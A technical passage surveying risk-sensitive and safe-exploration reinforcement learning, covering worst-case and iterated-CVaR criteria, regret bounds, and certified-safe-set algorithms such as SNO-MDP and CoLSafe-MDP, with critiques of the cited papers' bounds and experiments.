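An agent that jumps at once incurs a cost of F. Jumping has the lower worst-case cost whenever c/(1 − γ) is greater than F, whatever the value of k. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 per step, the agent jumps if F is less than 100. Without discounting, it always jumps, because the fall adds the same cost whenever it happens and walking first adds the cost of the steps. The criterion ignores that the walker will probably never fall.

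Another fault Gaskett found was that the agent learned a path very close to the edge when it took some random actions during learning. García and Fernández repeat Mihatsch and Neuneier's (2002) objection that the criterion is too restrictive because it gives full weight to extremely rare events that may never occur.

### Softer versions of the worst case

Gaskett's remedy, β-pessimistic Q-learning, mixes the best and the worst next action:

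$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma\big((1-\beta)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \beta \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\big) - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Here α is the learning rate, and β is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the entropic parameter. At β = 0 the update is ordinary Q-learning. If the best action in the next state is worth 1 and the worst is a step off the edge worth −100, then β = 0.1 gives that state a value of −9.1. In Gaskett's tests, β = 0.5 made the agent as pessimistic as Q̂-learning, although it did sometimes reach the goal.

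García and Fernández write that β = 1 gives the minimax algorithm, but Heger's update takes the minimum over the possible outcomes of an action and assumes that the agent then chooses its best next action. Gaskett's update at β = 1 averages over the outcomes and takes the minimum over the agent's next actions. The weight β therefore represents the risk that the agent loses control of its own actions. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, use a formula of the same form, where the weight is the probability that an attacker takes control in the next state. They prove that the values converge to the optimal ones for an agent under that threat, without the agent needing to experience an attack. However, someone has to supply the attack probability, and the agent has to know how bad its worst action is, which it normally learns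 by taking that action.

Mihatsch and Neuneier instead soften Heger's treatment of luck. Their agent multiplies the TD error by 1 − κ when the error is positive and by 1 + κ when it is negative, with κ between −1 and 1. A positive κ therefore gives worse-than-expected outcomes more weight than better-than-expected ones. For B, the estimate settles at the mean of 1.4 when κ = 0, at about 0.36 when κ = 0.5, and at −4 when κ = 0.9. As κ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the worst outcome, −10. An agent with κ = 0.5 already prefers action A, which always gives a reward of 1.

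### A grid where every policy has the same worst outcome

In some environments, the agent cannot use the worst case to choose between actions. One example is the 6 by 6 grid mentioned earlier, from Geibel and Wysotzki's *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005). Eleven error states line two of its edges. One of the two goals is next to them, and the other is in the opposite corner. When a move goes astray, the agent moves in one of the three directions it did not choose.

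Any move can go in any direction, so every path through the grid is possible under every policy. Policies differ only in how likely each path is, which does not affect the worst case. Even a large penalty for entering an error state would not help, because the same disastrous path would remain possible whatever the agent did.

Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability of ending in an error state. Their agent learns this probability ρ alongside the ordinary value V and chooses actions by ξV − ρ. The weight ξ starts at 0, so the agent first seeks the safest policy. The algorithm then raises ξ until the risk in some state passes a chosen limit, here 0.13. The policy with the highest value had an average value of 0.46 over all starting cells but exceeded the limit in two of the 25 cells that were not error states. The safest policy met the limit in all 25 and had an average value of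 0.442. At ξ = 0.64 the algorithm found a policy between the two that also met the limit everywhere.

So a small sacrifice in value was enough once the agent had a measure that depends on probability. But García and Fernández point out that an agent learning such a measure has to visit error states repeatedly to estimate the risk.

### CVaR at every step

Heger also proposed a criterion that ignores any result with a probability below a chosen level. This removes the obsession with freak events but leaves the agent indifferent to how bad the ignored results are. CVaR keeps them in the average. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply it at every step of an episode:

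$$Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathrm{CVaR}^{\alpha}_{s' \sim P(\cdot|s,a)}\big(V_{h+1}(s')\big), \qquad V_h(s) = \max_a Q_h(s,a)$$

Here α is the fraction of worst outcomes, h is the step, and the value after the last step H is 0. At each step, the agent assumes that it will land in the worst fraction α of possible next states, ranked by value. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary risk-neutral equation. When α is below the smallest transition probability, only the worst next state counts, which is Heger's criterion for episodes of fixed length.

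This objective, called iterated CVaR, is stricter than the CVaR of the total reward. Suppose one route gives a reward of 10 unless the agent slips twice in a row, in which case it falls and gets 0. Each slip has a 10% chance. Another route always gives 5. A fall happens in 1% of runs, so the worst tenth of runs on the first route averages (0.01 × 0 + 0.09 × 10)/0.1 = 9, and an agent that maximises the 10% CVaR of the total reward takes that route. Iterated CVaR instead takes the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, which is a slip both times. The first route's value is then 0, so an agent that maximises iterated CVaR takes the second.

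Du and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between two medical treatments, but the example fails because of an arithmetic error. When they calculate the CVaR of the safer treatment's total cost, they treat an outcome with cost 0.5 as almost all of the worst 5%, although its probability is only 1.98%. The correct CVaR is 0.2, not 0.501. This is lower than the other treatment's 0.43, so both criteria choose the same treatment.

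Iterated CVaR has the advantage that the best action depends only on the current state and step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* explains that an agent maximising the CVaR of the total reward must also consider the reward it has received so far. It also shows that iterated CVaR amounts to planning against an opponent who may multiply the probability of any next state by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. At α = 0.1, the opponent can turn a 2% chance of a crash into a 20% chance at every step.

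However, the opponent cannot make an outcome possible if its probability is 0. An agent that estimates probabilities by counting assigns probability 0 to a crash it has never seen, and multiplying that by 10 still gives 0, so the objective accounts only for dangers the agent has already seen.

### How ICVaR-RM learns

Du and colleagues' main algorithm, ICVaR-RM (the last two letters stand for regret minimisation), takes the fraction α, the number of episodes K and a permitted failure probability δ. The agent knows the reward of every state and action, between 0 and 1, but has to learn where each action leads. Before the first episode, it computes

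$$L = \log\frac{5KHSA}{\delta}$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step to the first and computes an optimistic value for every state and action:

$$\bar Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{\, r(s,a) + \mathrm{CVaR}^{\alpha}_{s' \sim \hat P}\big(\bar V_{h+1}(s')\big) + \frac{H}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{L}{n(s,a)}},\; H \Big\}$$

The first term is the known reward. The second is the CVaR of the next state's value under the estimated probabilities P̂, the shares of past tries that led to each next state. The third is the exploration bonus, where n(s,a) is the number of tries of action a in state s so far. The minimum caps the value at H, since no episode can earn more than 1 per step.

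The agent then sets V̄ at each state to the highest Q̄ there and plans to take the corresponding action. After working back to the first step, it follows this plan for the whole episode, adds the transitions it saw to its counts, and starts again.

The bonus covers the possible error in the estimated CVaR. An average over the worst tenth of outcomes uses only about a tenth of the data, so its error can be much larger than that of an ordinary mean, and the factor 1/α allows for this. With high probability, the bonus exceeds the error, so Q̄ never falls below the true value and the agent cannot permanently overlook a good action.

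### The regret bound and its two factors

Du and colleagues measure regret in iterated CVaR, as the gap between the best policy's value and that of the policy the agent used, summed over all episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{w_{\min}}},\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha^{H-1}}}\Big\}\cdot\frac{HS\sqrt{KHA}}{\alpha}\,\log\frac{KHSA}{\delta}$$

where w_min is the smallest probability with which any policy that can reach some state at some step does so. The bound grows with the square root of K.

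The factor 1/√(α^{H−1}) comes from assuming bad luck at every step. Each of the H − 1 moves between states in an episode can multiply a state's weight, relative to its actual frequency, by up to 1/α. With α = 0.1 and H = 10, a state can be weighted up to a billion times its frequency, and the factor is the square root of that, about 31,600. The other factor, 1/√w_min, applies when it is smaller, which happens when no state is so hard to reach. If the rarest state has a probability of 1 in 10,000, for example, 1/√w_min is 100.

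Even with the factor of 100, for 20 states, four actions and the same α and H, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret, KH, for the first 16 billion episodes, before counting the hidden constant and the logarithm. With the factor of 31,600, it does so for about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ episodes.

Better algorithms could improve parts of the bound, but Du and colleagues prove that neither factor can be avoided in general. Their hard example is a chain of states. At each link, the agent moves on with a small probability μ and otherwise usually ends up somewhere good. At the end of the chain, it chooses between actions that differ slightly in their chance of a bad result. If μ is greater than α, the worst fraction α of outcomes at each link consists entirely of moving on, so the value at the start depends mainly on a choice the agent hardly ever faces. With five links and μ = 0.2, it reaches that choice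 in one episode out of 625. This lower bound comes from rare states, just as the exponential lower bound for the entropic measure comes from rare failures.

### Low regret with thousands of crashes

Du and colleagues recommend iterated CVaR for tasks such as flying an unmanned helicopter, where a crash is unacceptable. The objective suits such tasks, but the algorithm can crash the helicopter many times while it learns.

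The reason is the exploration bonus, as it was for Fei and colleagues' RSVI. The bonus is at least H as long as √(L/n)/α is at least 1, that is, until n exceeds L/α². Up to that point the action has the highest possible value, regardless of its record and whether it is harmless or fatal.

Suppose the agent plays a million episodes of ten steps with 20 states, four actions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. L is then about 25, so each action keeps the maximum value for about 2,500 tries. If one action always ends in a crash in a state that the agent visits every episode, the agent will crash about 2,500 times before it can rule that action out, unless some alternative also stays at the maximum throughout. A second such action in the same state would add another 2,500 crashes.

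An agent could meet a far stricter regret bound than the one Du and colleagues prove and still destroy 2,500 helicopters. Each crash adds at most 10 points of regret, the most available in an episode, so 2,500 crashes add at most 25,000 points, or 0.025 per episode averaged over the million episodes.

Greater risk aversion makes this worse. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the objective much more cautious, but it multiplies L/α² by 100, so the agent needs about 250,000 tries to rule the action out. Estimating a smaller tail takes more data, which the optimistic agent collects by acting. Du and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy in as few episodes as possible, but its guarantee likewise covers only the number of episodes, regardless of what happens in them.

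### The experiments

Du and colleagues tested ICVaR-RM in an environment where the agent moves through a series of layers. Each layer after the first has three states, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.4. All actions but one are risky, leading to the 1 state or the 0 state with equal probability. The safer action leads to the 0.4 state with probability 0.999 and otherwise to the 0 state. The risky actions earn 0.5 per move on average and the safer one 0.3996. At α = 0.05, however, the CVaR of a single move is 0 for the risky actions and 0.392 for the safer one.

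Over 20 runs, ICVaR-RM had much lower regret than the risk-neutral algorithm EULER and the improved entropic algorithm of Fei and colleagues. The comparison with EULER shows little, because EULER maximises the mean, and the ordinary actions are the right choice for that. Du and colleagues report only regret, not how often each agent ended up in a worthless state.

The results are also hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. In the basic setting, with α = 0.05, five steps, 13 states, five actions and 10,000 episodes, L/α² is about 8,760. An agent visits each state at most once per episode, so it cannot try every action that many times in any state. Every state therefore keeps the maximum value throughout the experiment, and all actions tie in every layer except the last, where the choice no longer affects the reward. The agent's behaviour would then depend entirely on how the program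 breaks ties, so the experiment presumably used a smaller bonus than the published one or a tie-breaking rule that happened to help.

Du and colleagues write that regret rose with α and that this matches their theory. But their upper bound falls as α rises.

### Worst Path learning

Making α smaller and smaller does not lead to a useful guarantee for the worst case, because the bound for ICVaR-RM grows without limit. Du and colleagues therefore treat the worst case separately, as Worst Path learning, with the equation

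$$Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \min_{s':\,P(s'|s,a)>0} V_{h+1}(s')$$

The value is the lowest total reward that can still follow. It doesn't depend on the probabilities of the next states, so the agent only needs a map of the possible transitions.

The MaxWP algorithm combines Heger's idea with a learned model, a map of the next states the agent has seen after each action. It replaces the minimum over all possible next states with a minimum over those in the map. It computes values backwards through the episode, takes the action with the highest value at each step, and updates the map afterwards. It needs no exploration bonus, because a missing entry in the map can only make a value too high. An action with an undiscovered danger therefore looks better than it is, and the agent keeps taking it until the danger appears or a better action turns up. For the same reason, an action without any entries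 has to start with a high value.

Regret stops growing once the agent has discovered the transitions that matter, so the bound does not contain K at all. It is of order

$$\sum_{(s,a)} \frac{H}{v_{\min}(s,a)\; p_{\min}(s,a)}\,\log\frac{SA}{\delta}$$

where v_min(s,a) is the smallest probability of trying the action at least once in an episode, over all policies that ever try it, and p_min(s,a) is the probability of its rarest possible outcome. Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound in which both probabilities appear in the same way.

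A constant bound can still be very large. Suppose an agent reaches a state in one episode out of 100, and an action there has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal result. With H = 10, S = 20, A = 4 and δ = 0.05, this action alone adds about 7.4 million to the bound, ignoring the hidden constant. Since regret can grow by at most 10 per episode, the bound gives no useful limit on regret for the first 740,000 episodes.

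MaxWP does far less damage than ICVaR-RM when an action is clearly fatal. The first crash lowers the action's value to the minimum, and the agent does not repeat the action while it has a better one. It therefore crashes about once for each dangerous action, whereas ICVaR-RM may crash thousands of times. One crash per action might be acceptable for a robot that the experimenter can repair, but not for a helicopter that nobody can rebuild.

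Regret again misrepresents the damage, this time by overstating it. An agent comparing A with B from the earlier table tries B about 20 times on average by the time it sees the first loss. Worst-path regret is 11 for each try, the gap between A's worst result of 1 and B's of −10. The total is 220, although 19 of the 20 tries did no harm.

The agent also cannot tell when it has finished learning, because it cannot distinguish a next state that is hard to reach from one that does not exist. Du and colleagues therefore could not give a rule for stopping and returning a safe policy. An agent that does discover a one-in-a-million loss will permanently reject the action that caused it, which is the excessive caution that Gaskett found in Q̂-learning.

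### Larger problems and shorter learning

A table of states is impractical for most real tasks. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*, describe each transition probability as a weighted sum of d known features, so that experience in one state improves the estimates for others. Their regret bound,

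$$\sqrt{\alpha^{-(H+1)}\,(d^2H^4 + dH^6)\,K}$$

up to logarithmic factors, depends on d and not on the number of states. The exponential factor remains, and a matching lower bound shows that it has to. They also extend the method to agents that learn their rewards from people's comparisons of pairs of runs. Chen and colleagues present the framework as a way to guarantee safety at each decision, but they prove bounds on regret, and their algorithms add optimistic bonuses as ICVaR-RM does. Shared features could let an agent learn about similar dangers from one crash, but the bound does not limit the number of crashes.

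Other risk measures applied at each step show the same exponential growth. Ruszczyński and Zhang, in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, use measures based on small batches of N samples and prove a regret bound of order H²N^H√K. For the CVaR of the total reward, Wang, Kallus and Sun prove a lower bound of √(SAK/α) in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023), with rewards scaled so that an episode earns at most 1. This bound has no exponential factor, and their algorithm nearly matches it. The exponential factor therefore comes from applying the risk measure at every step. One episode in ten falls in the worst tenth however long the episodes are, but ten steps in a row almost never all fall in their worst tenths.

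A simulator that the agent can query for any state and action removes the exponential factor for iterated CVaR too, because the agent no longer has to wait for rare states. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR* (2025) studies this setting with a discount factor γ in place of a fixed episode length. The agent draws the same number of samples for every action in every state, estimates the transition probabilities from them, and solves the CVaR equation for the estimated model. To come within ε of the best value it needs at most about

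$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\alpha^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, apart from logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, that is 10¹⁰ times SA/ε². The entropic measure, by contrast, stays exponentially expensive even with a simulator. If α is at least γ, so that the agent ignores only a few of the best outcomes, the requirement for iterated CVaR drops to that of risk-neutral learning.

Learning for the worst case takes on the order of SA/p_min samples, where p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the environment. The upper and lower bounds agree on this order. A danger that occurs once in a million tries therefore takes about a million tries per action to find, but these tries are simulated and do no damage.

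*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) extends iterated CVaR to planning problems where the agent has to infer its state from incomplete observations.

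## Exploration inside a set of states certified as safe

An agent using ICVaR-RM can crash thousands of times because its exploration bonus can outweigh its risk estimate. A different design uses a pessimistic estimate of risk to determine which states the agent may enter, and uses an optimistic bonus only to choose among those states, so even a very large bonus cannot make a forbidden action available.

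### Policies that keep a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to get home. Most theory about exploration assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can eventually repair every mistake. A crashed helicopter can't. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore imagine that someone recalls the agent at a random time T, and they allow only policies for which

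$$\Pr\big(\text{the agent gets from } S_T \text{ back to } s_0\big) \ge \delta$$

Here s₀ is the home state, S_T is the state at the time of recall, and δ is a safety level that the user sets. The probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about the world. A single return policy must work for all the models the agent considers plausible. Entering a state is therefore unsafe if the way back is either up or left and the agent doesn't know which, even though a way back certainly exists.

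Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a lower bound on the probability instead. They compute the bound by replacing the plausible models with their average and subtracting a penalty for the uncertainty lost in averaging.

Suppose the way home leads up a ledge, and there is a 0.8 probability that the ledge is low enough for the agent to climb. If it is too high, every attempt will fail. In the average model, however, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 regardless of earlier failures, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home. The penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, and the agent needs 1.25 attempts on average in this model, so the total penalty of 0.4 lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.6. The bound never overstates the true probability of getting home, which is 0.8 here, but it makes the agent too cautious by doubling the estimated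 chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.4.

The agent first computes the best return policy. It then maximises reward plus an exploration bonus, subject to the limit on the chance of getting stuck. In small grids, the bonus was proportional to the number of unseen neighbouring cells that a move would reveal. In a larger test, a simulated rover explored 2 km by 1 km of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. It could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb slopes of only up to 5°. Its bonus measured how much it would learn about the heights around it.

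| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty about the map (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average model without the penalty did just as badly, even at δ = 0.98. Caution can therefore make exploration more efficient as well as safer in environments with traps.

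However, the safety level applies to each plan separately, and the agent makes a new plan after every step, with its current state as the new home. The small risks allowed in each plan can therefore add up to a large risk over a whole run.

### From safe policies to safe states

Moldovan and Abbeel argue that safety can also depend on how often the agent visits a state, so the simpler method of labeling states as safe or unsafe and keeping the agent among the safe ones fails in general. If a shortcut has a 1% chance of a fatal fall, taking it once is fairly safe, but an agent that takes it 500 times has less than a 1% chance of surviving.

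The objection does not apply if every action has one certain result. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) assume this in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their agent knows where each action leads but not which states are dangerous. Each state s has an unknown safety value, written g(s) here, and the agent must never enter a state where g(s) is below a threshold h. It gets a noisy measurement of g(s) at each state it visits.

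The agent enters a state that passes the safety test only if it can get there from the certified safe set and return through states that also pass. These conditions are needed because a harmless state may lie behind dangerous ones or have no safe exit.

Turchetta and colleagues tested their algorithm, SafeMDP, on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a crater that a rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP checked both the safety values and the way back, and it explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe move. An agent that ignored the safety values crossed the crater's edge, and one that ignored the way back quickly reached a state from which it had no safe route to its next target.

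### Wachi and Sui's algorithm

SafeMDP maps the safe area but ignores rewards. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add a second stage that seeks them. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP (for "safe near-optimal"), rests on these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, and the agent knows the single result of every action.
- The agent starts in a non-empty set S₀ of states that someone already knows to be safe.
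- The safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance, so |g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L·d(s,s′), and the agent knows this Lipschitz constant L.
- The safety and reward functions are smooth in a further sense. Each has a bounded norm, a measure of its size and roughness, and the agent knows the bounds.
- The measurement noise rarely takes extreme values, and the agent knows its scale.

The agent estimates safety with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every state, visited or not, a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s). σ is small near a measurement and grows with distance. The range of plausible safety values is μ(s) ± √β σ(s), where β sets the level of caution. The agent intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the lower bound l(s) never decreases and the upper bound u(s) never increases.

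In the first stage, the agent expands the certified safe set. A state s passes the safety test if some state s′ that is already in the set satisfies

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

The agent adds s if s also passes the checks for a way in and a way back. With u in place of l, the same rules give an optimistic set of states that may turn out to be safe. The agent's candidates for its next measurement are the certified states where a favorable result could certify new states. It takes the shortest certified path to the candidate with the widest interval, and stops when every candidate's interval is narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

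In the second stage, the agent values each state at μᵣ(s) + √α σᵣ(s), the upper end of its interval for the reward. The second term is an exploration bonus, in which α plays the role of β. The agent plans the best route under these values using only certified states, so a high bonus can lead it to unfamiliar states inside the safe set but not outside it.

Expanding the certified set as far as possible can waste time if the remaining states offer little reward. Wachi and Sui therefore add an early-stopping test. The agent assumes the lowest plausible rewards inside the certified set and the highest plausible rewards in the rest of the optimistic set. If the best plan under these assumptions stays inside the certified set, the agent stops expanding it.

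### What the theorems guarantee

Wachi and Sui prove three theorems. By the first, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every state that the agent visits is safe. After at most t\* steps, the certified set also contains every state that an agent could safely learn about to accuracy ε. This probability covers the whole run, unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's. The deadline t\* is the smallest number for which

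$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\Gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C\,|\bar R_0(S_0)|\,D}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of safely reachable states, D the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, Γ the most that t measurements can reveal about the safety function, and C a constant that depends on the noise. For 300 reachable cells in a 20 by 20 grid, with a noise level of 0.075 and ε = 0.15, the right-hand side is about 780,000. The deadline is that number times β and Γ, so it is far too late to be of practical use.

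The second theorem concerns reward. With high probability, the agent's policy satisfies

$$V \ge V^* - V_{\max}\left(\Delta + \frac{\Sigma}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

at all but t\* steps. V\* is the value of the best policy within the safely reachable states, R_max the largest reward, V_max = R_max/(1 − γ) the largest possible value, and Σ a bound on the remaining uncertainty about rewards. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, V_max is 100, so a failure probability of 0.05 alone allows a shortfall of 5. By the third theorem, the same kind of guarantee holds with early stopping, where the time at which the agent stops expanding the set replaces t\*.

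All three results need valid confidence intervals. Wachi and Sui multiply σ by the square root of β, but the theorem they take β from (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) multiplies σ by β itself. Their published intervals are therefore too narrow whenever β exceeds 1.

Wachi and Sui set β to 2 throughout their experiments instead of using its theoretical value. On a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes above 25° counted as unsafe, SNO-MDP earned 49% of the reward of an agent that knew everything in advance. Early stopping raised this to 78%. A variant that also weighs how likely each state is to turn out safe reached 81%, but it has no guarantee of near-optimal reward. SafeMDP earned 34%. None of the methods took an unsafe action, which is reassuring but doesn't test the theorem.

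Turchetta and colleagues also used β = 2, and they certified states directly from the Gaussian process, without L. Their theorem's formula for β includes the term 300Γ log³(t/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With δ = 0.05 and t = 100, this term is about 130,000 even if Γ is only 1, which would make the intervals more than 250 times as wide as with β = 2. With intervals that wide, an agent would hardly ever leave its starting set.

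*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested this shortcut in a simpler setting, where the agent can try any certified point without travelling to it. On one test function, intervals with a constant factor of 2 led to unsafe choices in 2,862 of 10,000 runs, although the agent had a correct bound on L. The average rate across 100 functions was about 4%. Valid intervals led to no unsafe choices, but in 30% of those runs the agent never started to explore. When the assumed norm was twice the true one, that share rose to 68%.

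The norm is the biggest problem because engineers cannot reliably bound it from what they know about a machine. The same study therefore based the safety test only on L and a noise bound, and used the Gaussian process only to choose where to explore next. This agent made no unsafe choices and failed to start in only 0.018% of runs, though it too was given a correct L.

### Certifying one neighbour at a time

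Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, bring this reliance on L to an agent that has to travel. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps the pessimistic and optimistic sets and the two stages but drops the Gaussian process and the assumption about the norm. It estimates a state's safety from a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ. In their experiments all weights are equal, and the true value then lies within b(s) of the average, where

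$$b(s) = L\lambda + \sigma\,\frac{\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+N}\right)}$$

N is the number of nearby measurements, |S| the number of states, σ here the scale of the noise, and δ the permitted probability of failure. The first term is necessary because the measurements may come from neighbouring states, whose values can differ by up to Lλ. More data reduces only the second term. With the settings for the paper's 20 by 20 grid (L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05), b is 0.33 after one measurement and 0.10 after a hundred, and never falls below 0.08.

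With probability at least 1 − δ, all these intervals contain the true values, for every state and at every time. Murali and colleagues show by induction that the agent then never enters an unsafe state. The starting states are safe by assumption. Now suppose that every state certified so far is safe, and that the agent certifies a new state s because a neighbour s′ passes the test. Then

$$g(s) \;\ge\; g(s') - L\,\|s-s'\| \;\ge\; l(s') - L\,\|s-s'\| \;\ge\; h$$

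The first inequality holds because g can't change faster than L. The second holds because the true value at s′ is at least its lower bound, and the third holds because s passed the test. So s is safe, and the same argument applies to the next state. Since the agent moves only among certified states, every state it visits is safe.

Suppose the safety threshold h is 0, the Lipschitz constant L is 1, and the lower bound on the safety value at a measured state is 0.5. A state at distance 0.3 from it then has a safety value of at least 0.2, and a state at distance 0.5 has at least 0. The agent can therefore certify every state within distance 0.5 of the measured one without visiting it.

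Now suppose that the safety value can actually fall by 3 per unit of distance. If the measured state has a safety value of exactly 0.5, the value may reach 0 at a distance of 0.17 and −1 at a distance of 0.5. The agent still certifies the whole disc, although only the inner ninth of its area is guaranteed to be safe. Measuring the centre more accurately doesn't help, because the lower bound there was already correct. The failure probability δ doesn't cover this error, because the theorem holds only if L is correct.

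The guarantee for reward is weaker. Murali and colleagues bound the shortfall by 2b̄/(1 − γ), where b̄ is the target for b and must exceed Lλ. At their settings the bound is more than 16, out of a maximum value of 100 if rewards are at most 1. The proof also uses a lemma from Wachi and Sui that requires the certified set to already contain all the states an agent could safely learn about. Wachi and Sui prove that this condition holds for their Gaussian process, but Murali and colleagues give no such proof for their estimator. It is safer to read the result as near-optimality among the states that the agent has certified.

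### Speed and results

The main advantage of CoLSafe-MDP over a Gaussian process is speed. A Gaussian process uses all earlier measurements, and its computing time grows with the cube of their number. CoLSafe-MDP keeps only running totals for each state. A new measurement changes the totals of the states within λ, which takes the same time however many measurements came before.

In a randomly generated 20 by 20 grid, Murali and colleagues found that CoLSafe-MDP's computing time stayed almost flat between 50 and 300 rounds, while SNO-MDP's rose steeply. Both methods reached a similar reward without an unsafe step. CoLSafe-MDP needed more rounds, and so more steps in the world, because it expands its safe set more cautiously. This suits a rover with a weak processor, but not a machine that wears out with use.

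The second test used a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes above 29° were unsafe.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first stage | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the second stage | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Unsafe steps | 0 | 1 |
| Certified states reported | 1,979 | 674 |

The first stage was about 14 times as fast, but the two stages together were only 2.4 times as fast. The last row can't be a correct count of cells, because the grid has 1,600 cells and a sixth of them are unsafe. The claim that CoLSafe-MDP certifies nearly three times as many safe states therefore needs checking. Murali and colleagues also had to change the settings of SNO-MDP to reproduce its earlier results, so some of the difference in reward may come from tuning.

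More important for safety, the paper reused L = 0.08 from the artificial grid and doesn't report whether the Martian slopes satisfy it. If they don't, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the run, even though it had no unsafe steps.

### Choosing L

The method's safety thus depends on one number that the user has to supply. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) argues that a bound on L is more intuitive than a bound on the norm, and adds that one can approximate L from data.

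Estimating L during learning is risky, though. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* points out that the measurements used for the estimate would already have to be safe. The estimate would also tend to be too low, which is the dangerous direction. Apart from noise, the steepest slope between visited states can't exceed the true maximum, and it can be much lower if the agent has visited only flat regions. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes L as about as hard to estimate as the norm it replaces.

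Choosing a very large L is safe but can stop exploration. In the example with a lower bound of 0.5, L = 3 reduces the certified radius to 0.17, so if the cells are 0.2 apart, the agent can't certify a single neighbour. A single constant also has to cover the steepest region, which makes the agent overly cautious in flat regions. Murali and colleagues propose local constants as future work.

Uncertainty further reduces the area that the agent can certify as safe. With the paper's settings and neighbouring cells one unit apart, the average at a state has to exceed the threshold by at least 0.16 before the agent can use that state to certify a neighbour. Half of this margin comes from b and half from the distance. On the Martian grid, the agent can therefore expand the safe set only from places where the slope is below about 21°, although it may stand on slopes of up to 29°.

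For continuous states, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* leaves L out of the safety test and takes its upper bound on a state's hazard directly from the Gaussian process. The test still depends on the assumption behind L, now through the kernel's length scale, which sets how far away a measurement still affects the hazard estimates. If the length scale is too long, the test certifies more states than the measurements justify.

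Any version also needs a quantity that gives warning before harm occurs. Slope works because the ground usually steepens over several metres. A frozen lake may give no such warning. If the agent can measure only whether the ice holds, the signal jumps from safe to fatal in one step, and no finite L bounds that jump.

### A safe start and a way back

The agent also needs a safe place to start, because it can't certify anything without measurements. This is often easy to arrange. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* gives the example of a robot arm that must avoid an obstacle, where settings that barely move the arm are a safe start. A rover can start at its landing site if it can stand still there. A safe start is harder to find for a helicopter already in the air, because doing nothing is not safe.

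Requiring a way back excludes some harmless places. If a rover can roll down to a wide, flat plain but not climb up again, it will never go there, even if it could drive on the plain for years. This doesn't count as a loss in the theorems, where the agent is compared only with policies that keep to the safely reachable states. If those states offer a reward of 0.1 per step and the plain offers 1, an agent that collects 0.1 per step is still optimal by this standard.

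An agent that has to cross dangerous states to reach a safe region can't get there without breaking the safety rule. An agent that chooses settings for a controller can jump straight to a distant setting, but the usual safety test can't certify one on the far side of a dangerous range. *GoSafe* (2021) handles this case by trying a distant setting while monitoring the robot's state, and switching to a fallback policy in time if the robot comes too close to danger. It can find separate safe regions this way, but it requires assumptions about the robot's dynamics, as well as fallback policies that work from the states where the robot may need them.

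Knowing the result of every action is also a strong assumption. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* extends the certified sets and the safe-return check to handle random transitions. Methods for unknown continuous dynamics must also learn the transitions.

### Growth with dimension

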